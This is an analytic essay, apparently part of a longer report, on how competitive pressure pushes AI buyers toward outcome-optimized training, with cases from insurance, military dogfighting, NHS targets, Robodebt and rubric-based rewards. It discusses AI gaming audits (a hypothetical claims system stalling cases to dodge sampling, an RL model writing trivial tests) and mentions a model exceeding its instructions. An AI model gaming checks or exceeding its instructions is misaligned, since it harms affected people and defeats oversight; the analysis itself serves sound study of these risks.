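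With a penalty of 3 for breaking the agreement, trust begins to matter, because a developer does better by keeping the agreement if it thinks the other developer is more than 50% likely to keep it too. With any penalty above 4, keeping the agreement is better whatever the other does. If an inspector would catch only half the violations, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

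In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step agreement of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside each company, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators would make violations easier to catch. The second step would do most to reduce the pressure, but neither company can take it alone, and an agreement between competitors to slow down might break competition law, which renters used against RealPage. The third step depends on cooperation between rival governments.

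On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor's report could still damage a company's reputation, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers care about their reputations. But in the example above, the accord would help with detection and add little to the penalty.

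### Passing the test

Any enforceable rule needs a way to check compliance, and an outcome-optimized system can learn to pass the check. Suppose a regulator fined the insurer whenever skilled adjusters found too many wrongful decisions in a random sample of refusals. The insurer could add the expected fine to the cost that its system learns to lower. The system might then learn to leave doubtful claims open and keep requesting documents until claimants give up, because that is cheaper. Abandoned claims aren't refusals, so they would never appear in the sample.

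The regulator could also sample abandoned claims, and the fine would then help until the system found another way around it. Christiano expects this cycle of patching to become too complicated for people to follow. Rossini raises the same concern about Meta, which could obey the letter of its settlement while redesigning its apps to get around the limits. Direct messages, for example, are exempt from some of them.

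An imitation-based system is less likely to do this, because its training gives it no reward for passing the audit. It would leave a claim open about as often as the human adjusters did. A regulator worried about loopholes might therefore want to regulate the training method as well as the results. Apart from the limits on RealPage's data, none of these laws and settlements does so. They penalize harm, restrict particular features or require a person to be involved.

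A rule about training would be hard to write. If the law required insurers to use systems trained by imitation, a developer could comply by distilling the cost-cutting system into a copy, including its wrongful refusals. If the law set a minimum penalty weight β, the developer could use the cost-cutting model as the reference, and the penalty would keep the new system close to the wrong behaviour. The rule would have to specify whose behaviour the system copies, and the regulator would need to see the training data and rewards to check compliance. Evaluators working inside the companies could do this if the companies gave them access to more than the finished model.

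## Do states face the same pressure?

Governments write the laws that could restrain an insurer, but they also buy and run AI systems themselves. An army has rivals that may exploit any weakness. An ambulance service or a benefits office usually has no competitor to undercut it, but ministers still judge its managers by numbers.

### A dogfight without training rules

In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. A reinforcement learning agent from Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees, won, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). DARPA (2020) reported that the agent then beat a human F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in five straight dogfights. The pilot had recently graduated from the Air Force's course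 for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

The agent reportedly scored many of its hits head-on, firing as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide. Records of practice flights would therefore contain few examples for an imitator to learn from. The agent could try the attack any number of times in a simulator without endangering anyone.

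The AI also always knew exactly what both aircraft were doing, which no pilot does in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). An Air Force weapons school graduate quoted in the article called its aiming "superhuman". The 5–0 score therefore combines real skill, perfect information and a willingness to take risks that the simulator didn't penalise, and, like the insurer's $2, it doesn't separate their contributions.

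In 2023, agents trained in a similar way flew a real aircraft, the X-62A (a modified F-16), in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agents had learned from "billions" of simulations under various rules of engagement rather than from pilots' reports.

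This time the developers had to make the agents respect flight-safety norms. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that they wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and sometimes revised the flight software within a day. The tests began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. At that distance they were just over a second from colliding, if 1,200 miles per hour was their combined speed.

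DARPA said the agents never broke the training rules. The safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concluded that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot, which goes further than the evidence because the programme had made only 21 test flights. An agent that broke a rule on one flight in ten would have an 11% chance of breaking none in 21 flights.

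Still, the X-62A is good evidence that an outcome-trained system can follow human norms when engineers can write them down. It is easy to specify a minimum distance between aircraft, but hard to specify fairness to a claimant or, as in the Tartu driving study, giving way at a junction.

The programme could also have shown how much the norms reduced performance, because the same kind of agent had fought with and without them. But Hefron declined to say who won the real dogfights, because the results were classified. Training rules also exist mainly to keep pilots alive in peacetime. In a war, an air force that thought the limits were making it lose fights could remove them with a software update.

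### Human judgment by directive

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development begins and again before troops receive them.

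According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, human judgment in this sense means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander might exercise it by switching on an air-defence system for an hour over a particular stretch of sea. The directive therefore does not rule out a weapon trained entirely on results, provided that it passes review and a person decides how to use it in this broader sense.

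Suppose soldiers at a base spot ten attack drones two kilometres away, flying at 150 kilometres an hour. The drones will arrive in 48 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the base can stop only four. Pressure from a rival therefore first pushes a state to remove the approval step. Without that step, an imitation-based gun could fire as quickly as an outcome-optimized one. The imitation-based gun would perform worse later, when the drones flew in a way no human gunner had faced or when the best response was one no gunner would try.

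The directive already exempts some defences against sudden or massed attacks from senior review, and its rules may soon loosen further. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but by late November the department did not appear to have published an update to the 2023 text.

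Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rushed update to the directive might shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, was less worried, though neither man could know what the new text would contain. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change", and that updating the directive made sense as the technology changed.

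Hegseth's other orders show more clearly how rivalry affects a military buyer. In September 2026 he told commanders to weigh the risk of delaying a counter-drone system alongside the risk of using it. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Similarly, landlords who used RealPage had to do more work to refuse the recommended rent than to accept it.

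Delay can be very dangerous, though. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a report on a new US command for autonomous warfare. A reviewer who holds back a working defence for six months may cause more deaths than one who approves a flawed one. The memo also leaves the rules on using these systems unchanged. But soldiers and their commanders notice at once when they lack a defence, while they may not discover that a weapon is bad at choosing whom to shoot until it makes a terrible mistake.

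### What one military buyer wanted

A dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic gives a rare view of what a state buyer asks for. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which shut it out of military contracts.

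On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority shared the department's concern that restrictions built into a model might make an important operation fail (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly limiting its product. In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

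The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Whatever the courts decide, the department's position is evidence against the hope that a military would value an imitation-based AI for being reluctant where a decent person would be. An AI that faithfully imitated conscientious officers would sometimes refuse a task, as they do, and the department treated the possibility of refusal as a security risk. NSPM-11 makes this a general policy by requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Nguyen and Horowitz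 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

However, the department wanted a model that follows its commanders' orders, and it did not ask for outcome training. A system that finds its own way to a high score may also be bad at following orders. A general has good reason to distrust a weapon that might act in ways its own side does not expect, just as OpenAI distrusted GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its instructions. A military that values obedience might therefore accept a lower score from a more predictable system, though that system would not necessarily make decisions as people do.

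### Ambulances and the eight-minute line

England's health service faced little of this kind of rivalry in the early 2000s, but its managers were under heavy pressure to hit targets. From 2001 to 2005, the National Health Service published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust (the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service), based largely on a few key targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as "naming and shaming". The episode involved no machine learning, so it is evidence about officials rather than algorithms.

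Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some trusts managed only about 40% before this target counted towards their star ratings. Within a year of the change, even the worst reached nearly 70%.

Inspectors then found that a third of the trusts had "corrected" some of their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as the response time increases. In the corrected records, the number of calls jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after. A trust that handled 10,000 of these calls and reached 7,200 in time could hit the target without reaching any patient sooner, by recording 300 slightly late responses as on time.

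The target counted a response in seven minutes and 59 seconds as a success and one in eight minutes and one second as a failure. A manager therefore gained nothing by cutting a 20-minute wait to 12 minutes, though that might save a life. Trusts also disagreed about which calls were life-threatening, putting anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of them in that category. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases because of how the rules classified calls.

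Relabelling calls that were a minute late probably can't explain a rise from 40% to 70%, so many patients must have got an ambulance sooner. Bevan and Hood criticize the government for treating a part of good care as the whole and for assuming that errors and gaming in the measurements didn't matter, but they don't claim that targets failed. Officials had no rival health service that would have overtaken theirs if they had audited the figures more carefully.

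### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a worse case, and it also used no machine learning. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount each fortnight. If this was more than they had reported, and they couldn't prove otherwise, the government claimed they owed a debt.

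Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while receiving benefits. A human investigator could have avoided the mistake by asking the employer for payslips. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated system could start that many in a week.

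The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded the next year. The national budget included more than A$1 billion in promised savings from it. A royal commission later found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without a change in the law. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings of this kind, so other recipients had no way to learn of them.

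The government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment approving a settlement. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, or about A$260 for each person affected, to the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

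Australia as a whole would have been better off if it had never started the scheme. But the people who chose it would not have paid the compensation themselves, and some had left their jobs by the time it was due. The insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it loses a lawsuit. A wrongful debt also looked like a saving in the budget until somebody overturned it, just as a wrongful refusal appears as a lower cost in the insurer's accounts.

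Robodebt therefore supports step 3 of the argument independently of step 4. Officials based their choice on a measured number even though no rival would have overtaken Australia if they had kept checking payslips. Without a rival, the government could also reverse the decision. It went back to asking for evidence of what people had earned, and no competitor took advantage of the extra cost. An insurer in a price war, or an army at war, might not be able to reverse such a decision.

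### Courts, elections and secrecy

A government needs people to accept its decisions as legitimate, which gives it a reason to have a human hear appeals and explain refusals. Someone who loses a benefit can ask a court whether the decision was lawful, even if the mistake saved far more money than it cost. Australia's Robodebt scheme ended because its income averaging had no legal basis, so the court didn't need to calculate what fair treatment was worth.

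Elections were slower to help. Australia's governing coalition won re-election in May 2019, while the scheme was running. The people it affected amounted to less than 3% of the electorate. A new government elected in 2022 ordered the royal commission, so voters eventually helped to establish what had happened. By then the scheme had been over for more than two years.

Some agencies now have rules that would block another Robodebt. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids staff to deny government benefits based solely on an AI system's output. However, a revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive this prohibition, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The rule also sets no standard for how closely the human official must look at each case, a weakness it shares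 with laws that require a doctor's signature on an insurance refusal.

These pressures are weaker in defence. A welfare recipient who gets a debt letter can take it to a lawyer, but the public rarely finds out how a weapon chose its target. The defence department has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Secrecy prevents voters and most legislators from discovering a weapon's flaws, though it may also stop an enemy from exploiting them.

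Congress has tried to make up for some of this. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A separate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), would require the department to review and verify autonomous weapons. It would also set a policy on "maximizing autonomy", so even its sponsors aren't trying to keep the military from using more autonomy.

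A government could feel safer about restraint if its rivals were restrained too. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the victim had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. But it doesn't limit what either side trains, and the statements include no inspections or penalties. Earlier examples showed that an agreement needs both when trust is low.

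President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier the US had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

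The US and Chinese governments both say that people should stay in charge. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the meeting that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Either government could keep that promise, in the sense of Directive 3000.09, by having a commander decide when to activate a weapon, even if its training rewarded only hitting targets.

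## Where is the gap largest?

Outcome training gives a much larger advantage in fields where developers can run many trials. A developer can simulate a dogfight billions of times, but a government can rarely try the same welfare reform twice. The harm a large advantage does also varies by field.

### What widens the gap

A simplified picture of trial and error shows what the gap depends on. Suppose that a developer tries N ways of doing a job, scores each one and keeps the highest scorer, while an imitator does the job in the average way. If results follow a bell curve, the outcome-optimized system's expected advantage in the buyer's measured result is

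m_O − m_I = ρσz.

Here σ is the standard deviation of results across different ways of doing the job, and ρ is the correlation between the training score and the result the buyer measures. z is how many standard deviations the best of N attempts typically lies above the average. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million.

Real reinforcement learning is more efficient than this because each round of attempts builds on the last, but it depends on much the same things. Where people leave some room for improvement, four conditions widen the gap:

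1. Feedback is fast and cheap, so the developer can afford many attempts.
2. The score tracks what the buyer wants, so ρ is close to 1.
3. The developer can simulate or repeat the task, so failed attempts don't cost real customers.
4. Success doesn't depend on human partners. Simulated people differ from real ones, so a high score in practice may mean less in use, as it did for the self-taught Diplomacy agents.

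The second condition matters more than it might seem because z grows slowly. A million attempts with a correlation of 0.3 gain about as much as ten attempts with a correlation of 0.95, so a developer with a poor score can't make up for it with computing power alone.

### What makes a wide gap harmful

A wide gap may just mean that one product is much better. It becomes harmful when the damage from a bad proxy comes late or falls on other people. If a trading firm's software learns to follow a misleading signal, the firm loses its own money, often the same day, so it has a strong reason to change what the software is scored on. The insurer's cost-cutting system can refuse valid claims for years before the insurer itself suffers, if it ever does.

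The same reasoning applies to the unmeasured value u. If ways of handling claims that score well also tend to be worse for claimants, the claimants' loss grows with z too. Going from a thousand attempts to a million raises both the insurer's saving and the claimants' loss by half.

In practice, more attempts can produce a good score with a bad outcome, which can't happen in this picture. A proxy may track the goal for ordinary methods and fail for extreme ones. Reported crime, for example, stops tracking actual crime once the police start discouraging victims from reporting it, but anyone who watched only that figure would see steady improvement.

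### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar list of conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The tasks that suit training best have five properties:

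- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at once.
- The check follows the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Other tasks are the reverse. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

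Preparation can make work easier to check, so a field's place on the list of measurable work can change. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for a program. The insurer could create an answer key by paying experienced adjusters to agree on the right decision in 10,000 old claims.

Wei supports the law by noting that most of the benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he adds that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. These benchmarks therefore show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but they include few uncheckable ones for comparison. His stronger example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that makes guesses, checks them and builds on the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones.

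The insurer's cost per closed claim has most of these properties because it is quick to calculate, accurate and easy to rank. It lacks the first property, since claimants wouldn't agree that the cheapest decision is the best one, but a developer can train on it without their agreement. The law can therefore help predict which numbers AI will improve, but not reliably whether the people affected will welcome the results.

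### Rewards from written criteria

A hospital can't wait months to learn whether each piece of advice helped a patient, but a doctor can list what good advice should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned lists of this kind, called rubrics, into a training reward. For each medical question, one language model read a reference answer and wrote a set of criteria. A second model then judged the trained system's responses against them. In the simplest version, the reward is

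r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 if the response meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. An ordinary verifiable reward is the case with only one criterion.

One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric includes the calculation, the safe dose, the reason it is lower and several smaller points. Under the paper's weights, an answer that calculated correctly but recommended all 780 units could still earn between a third and a half of the marks, depending on how strictly the judge read the criteria. Another version of the method, which did better overall, avoids fixed weights by showing the judge the whole list and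 asking for a single mark out of ten.

The researchers also compared this training with imitation. They trained the same small model each way and tested the resulting models on 1,000 medical conversations, using criteria written by doctors.

| Training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL on a judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| RL on an overall mark, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
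| RL on criteria written by doctors | 34.8% |
| RL on criteria written by AI from reference answers | 35.9% |

This is a wide gap in a field where people once had few quick ways to score an answer. Part of it probably arose because the training with rewards resembled the test. The same judge model gave the rewards and marked the test, using checklists for both, and the imitator had never trained on a checklist. But some of the improvement carried over to a different kind of test. In a parallel experiment, a model trained with science rubrics did up to 7% better on multiple-choice questions than one trained on a judge's overall mark.

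Human expertise still mattered, as the score fell to 32.0% when the AI wrote criteria without seeing a reference answer. With rubrics, experts influence the system through the marking scheme instead of through their own behaviour. Their knowledge of what goes wrong may be the hardest part to transfer. Removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference to the test score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the AI-written ones were too vague, because anticipating serious mistakes often takes human intuition.

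Researchers have since applied written criteria much more widely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes one project that used automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and got better results than with either alone. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria from the public for questions on which people's values conflict, and found that the resulting scores could predict how other people would rank the answers. OpenAI has a test of everyday tasks, such as budgeting and caring for a relative, with rubrics written by about 100 ChatGPT users. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on it, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

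Good criteria take a lot of work to write, but a developer can reuse them for any number of attempts. LifeSciBench, a test of research tasks in the life sciences, has 19,020 criteria and 173 contributing scientists, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that machine checking will spread from proofs and software to all knowledge work, and that documents will come with a list of properties that language models have verified. His sample list includes accurate facts and consistent logic, but also a novel central idea, which is much harder to check.

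### Professionals as judges

Experts can also judge finished work without writing down their criteria. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, professionals compare an AI system's work with another professional's without being told which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work such as legal briefs and spreadsheets. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience.

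When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's work 47.6% of the time. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI now uses a second version with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that version than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

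All the models have had both imitation and outcome training, so these results don't compare the two. They do show that developers can now measure and compete over work that has no single right answer.

However, the tasks leave out much of what a good colleague does. The prompt contains all the necessary background, and the model gets one attempt. The tasks exclude work that involves talking to people or depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so an adjuster who phones a claimant about a missing receipt would get no credit for the call. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know.

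SemiAnalysis's GDPx, a harder test released in November 2026, requires models to find the background themselves. In one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). The tasks are also harder in other ways, so missing background can't explain all of the difference from GDPval.

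A win rate also doesn't distinguish narrow losses from disastrous ones. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing answers, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most about 2% of all its answers, which could still be far too many in a hospital.

Presentation also matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 came first at the launch mainly because of its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness raised its win rate by five points. Clients do care whether a spreadsheet is tidy, but tidiness is easier to notice than correctness.

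Checking the work is now a large part of its cost. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, worth $361, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. If a firm tries the model first, reviews the result and pays a person to redo it when it isn't good enough, the expected cost is about $86 + (1 − w) × $361, where w is the model's success rate. GPT-5's fee adds less than a dollar. At GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the total is about $306. At 84.9%, it would be about $141 if reviews cost the same, and the review would account for three-fifths of it. A firm under pressure to cut costs further would probably try to cut the review next, although a reviewer might notice a fault that no score includes.

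### Nine fields

The table below applies the conditions to nine fields. A system counts as better, rather than just higher-scoring, if the people it affects would still prefer it after seeing everything it did.

| Field | Likely gap and reason | Evidence | Better, or only scores better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and pricing | Wide: sellers count clicks and sales at once and can test changes on millions of people | YouTube's switch to RL brought its largest launch gain in two years | Better for sellers; customers may pay more or waste time |
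| Trading | Wide: profits arrive quickly and past prices allow endless practice | No direct comparison | Mostly better, because the owner pays for most mistakes; a crash can hurt others |
| Software | Wide: tests run in seconds | DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from automatic checks, but another RL-trained model learned to write trivial tests | Better if the tests are thorough |
| Driving | Medium: simulators are fast, but other drivers are people | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data had fewer at-fault collisions than imitation | Better in simulation, with some human data |
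| Customer service | Medium: companies count closed cases quickly, but customers differ from simulated ones | GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% with a simulated customer, according to OpenAI; Klarna brought people back | Probably better for routine requests; may only score better in disputes |
| Insurance claims | Wide on cost, which the insurer knows when it closes the file | No direct comparison | Better at reading files; only scores better when it refuses valid claims |
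| Medical advice | Medium and growing: checklists give a quick score, but health takes longer to measure | RL on criteria beat imitation by 35.9% to 20.4%, as Gunjal and colleagues found | Better at covering what doctors listed; effect on patients unknown |
| Teaching | Wide for next week's test, narrow for lasting understanding | No direct comparison | Probably only scores better if the test is the reward |
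| Policy advice | Narrow: each reform happens once and takes years to judge | No direct comparison | May learn to please ministers without advising them better |

Four of the rows are predictions because they are based only on the conditions. The most worrying cases combine a wide gap with costs that fall on other people. These include insurance claims and some pricing, such as rents set by software that was challenged in court.

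In teaching, the gap in raising test scores can differ from the gap in building understanding. A system could practise on thousands of pupils and learn which exercises raise the next test score, and a school that bought it would see results within a term. The pupils might discover only years later that they had learned to pass tests without understanding the subject. In policy advice, slow feedback gives imitation-based systems some protection, but only while nobody trains a competitor on a faster substitute, such as a minister's rating of the briefing.

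### What the criteria miss

In medicine and customer service, much depends on whether written criteria can include what people care about. On a hopeful reading, better measures bring outcome training closer to what people want, because once an expert can name a fault, training can reduce it. The insurer could add "asks only for documents the claimant is likely to have" and "explains how to appeal" to its rubric, and the system might soon do both more reliably than the insurer's adjusters. Many goals that seemed impossible to measure would then turn out to have been only difficult to write down.

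The other reading is that the optimization pressure shifts to whatever the criteria still miss. The insurer's system might learn to explain the appeal process in a way that meets the criterion but still discourages appeals. Whether the insurer could keep up by adding criteria depends on whether people can recognise bad work when they see it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano the view that checking a solution is generally easy, and suggests that most of the author's disagreement with him comes from that belief.

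Some recent results weakly support the second reading. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol against written criteria on a test of long office projects. Judges preferred Astra's analysis but liked its presentation less. On the company's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which means it would lose about 56% of direct comparisons. But Astra also took about half as many steps on those tasks, so it may have scored lower because it did less work. The results don't show that training on criteria made anything worse.

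It also matters who writes the criteria. The ChatGPT users who wrote rubrics for everyday tasks were describing help they wanted for themselves, but an insurance claimant has no say in the insurer's rubric. The first reading therefore seems more plausible where the people who bear the consequences write the criteria, and the second where somebody else does.

The insurer could test which reading is right by training a system on its rubric and saving copies at several stages. Experienced adjusters who had never seen the rubric would then review a random sample of each copy's decisions, including abandoned claims, and follow up with the claimants a year later. If the first reading is right, the adjusters' ratings should keep improving along with the rubric score. If the second is right, their ratings should level off and then fall while the rubric score keeps rising. The insurer should test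 an imitation-based system the same way, because the fall would favour imitation only if the ratings dropped below that system's.

The medical experiment can't settle this, because its final test used written criteria too. The insurer would also need to repeat its own experiment, each time adding the faults the adjusters found to the rubric and bringing in new adjusters. If the new adjusters found fewer and less serious faults each round, the criteria would be getting closer to what people want. If they kept finding faults as serious as the earlier ones, the longer rubric would only have replaced old faults with new ones.
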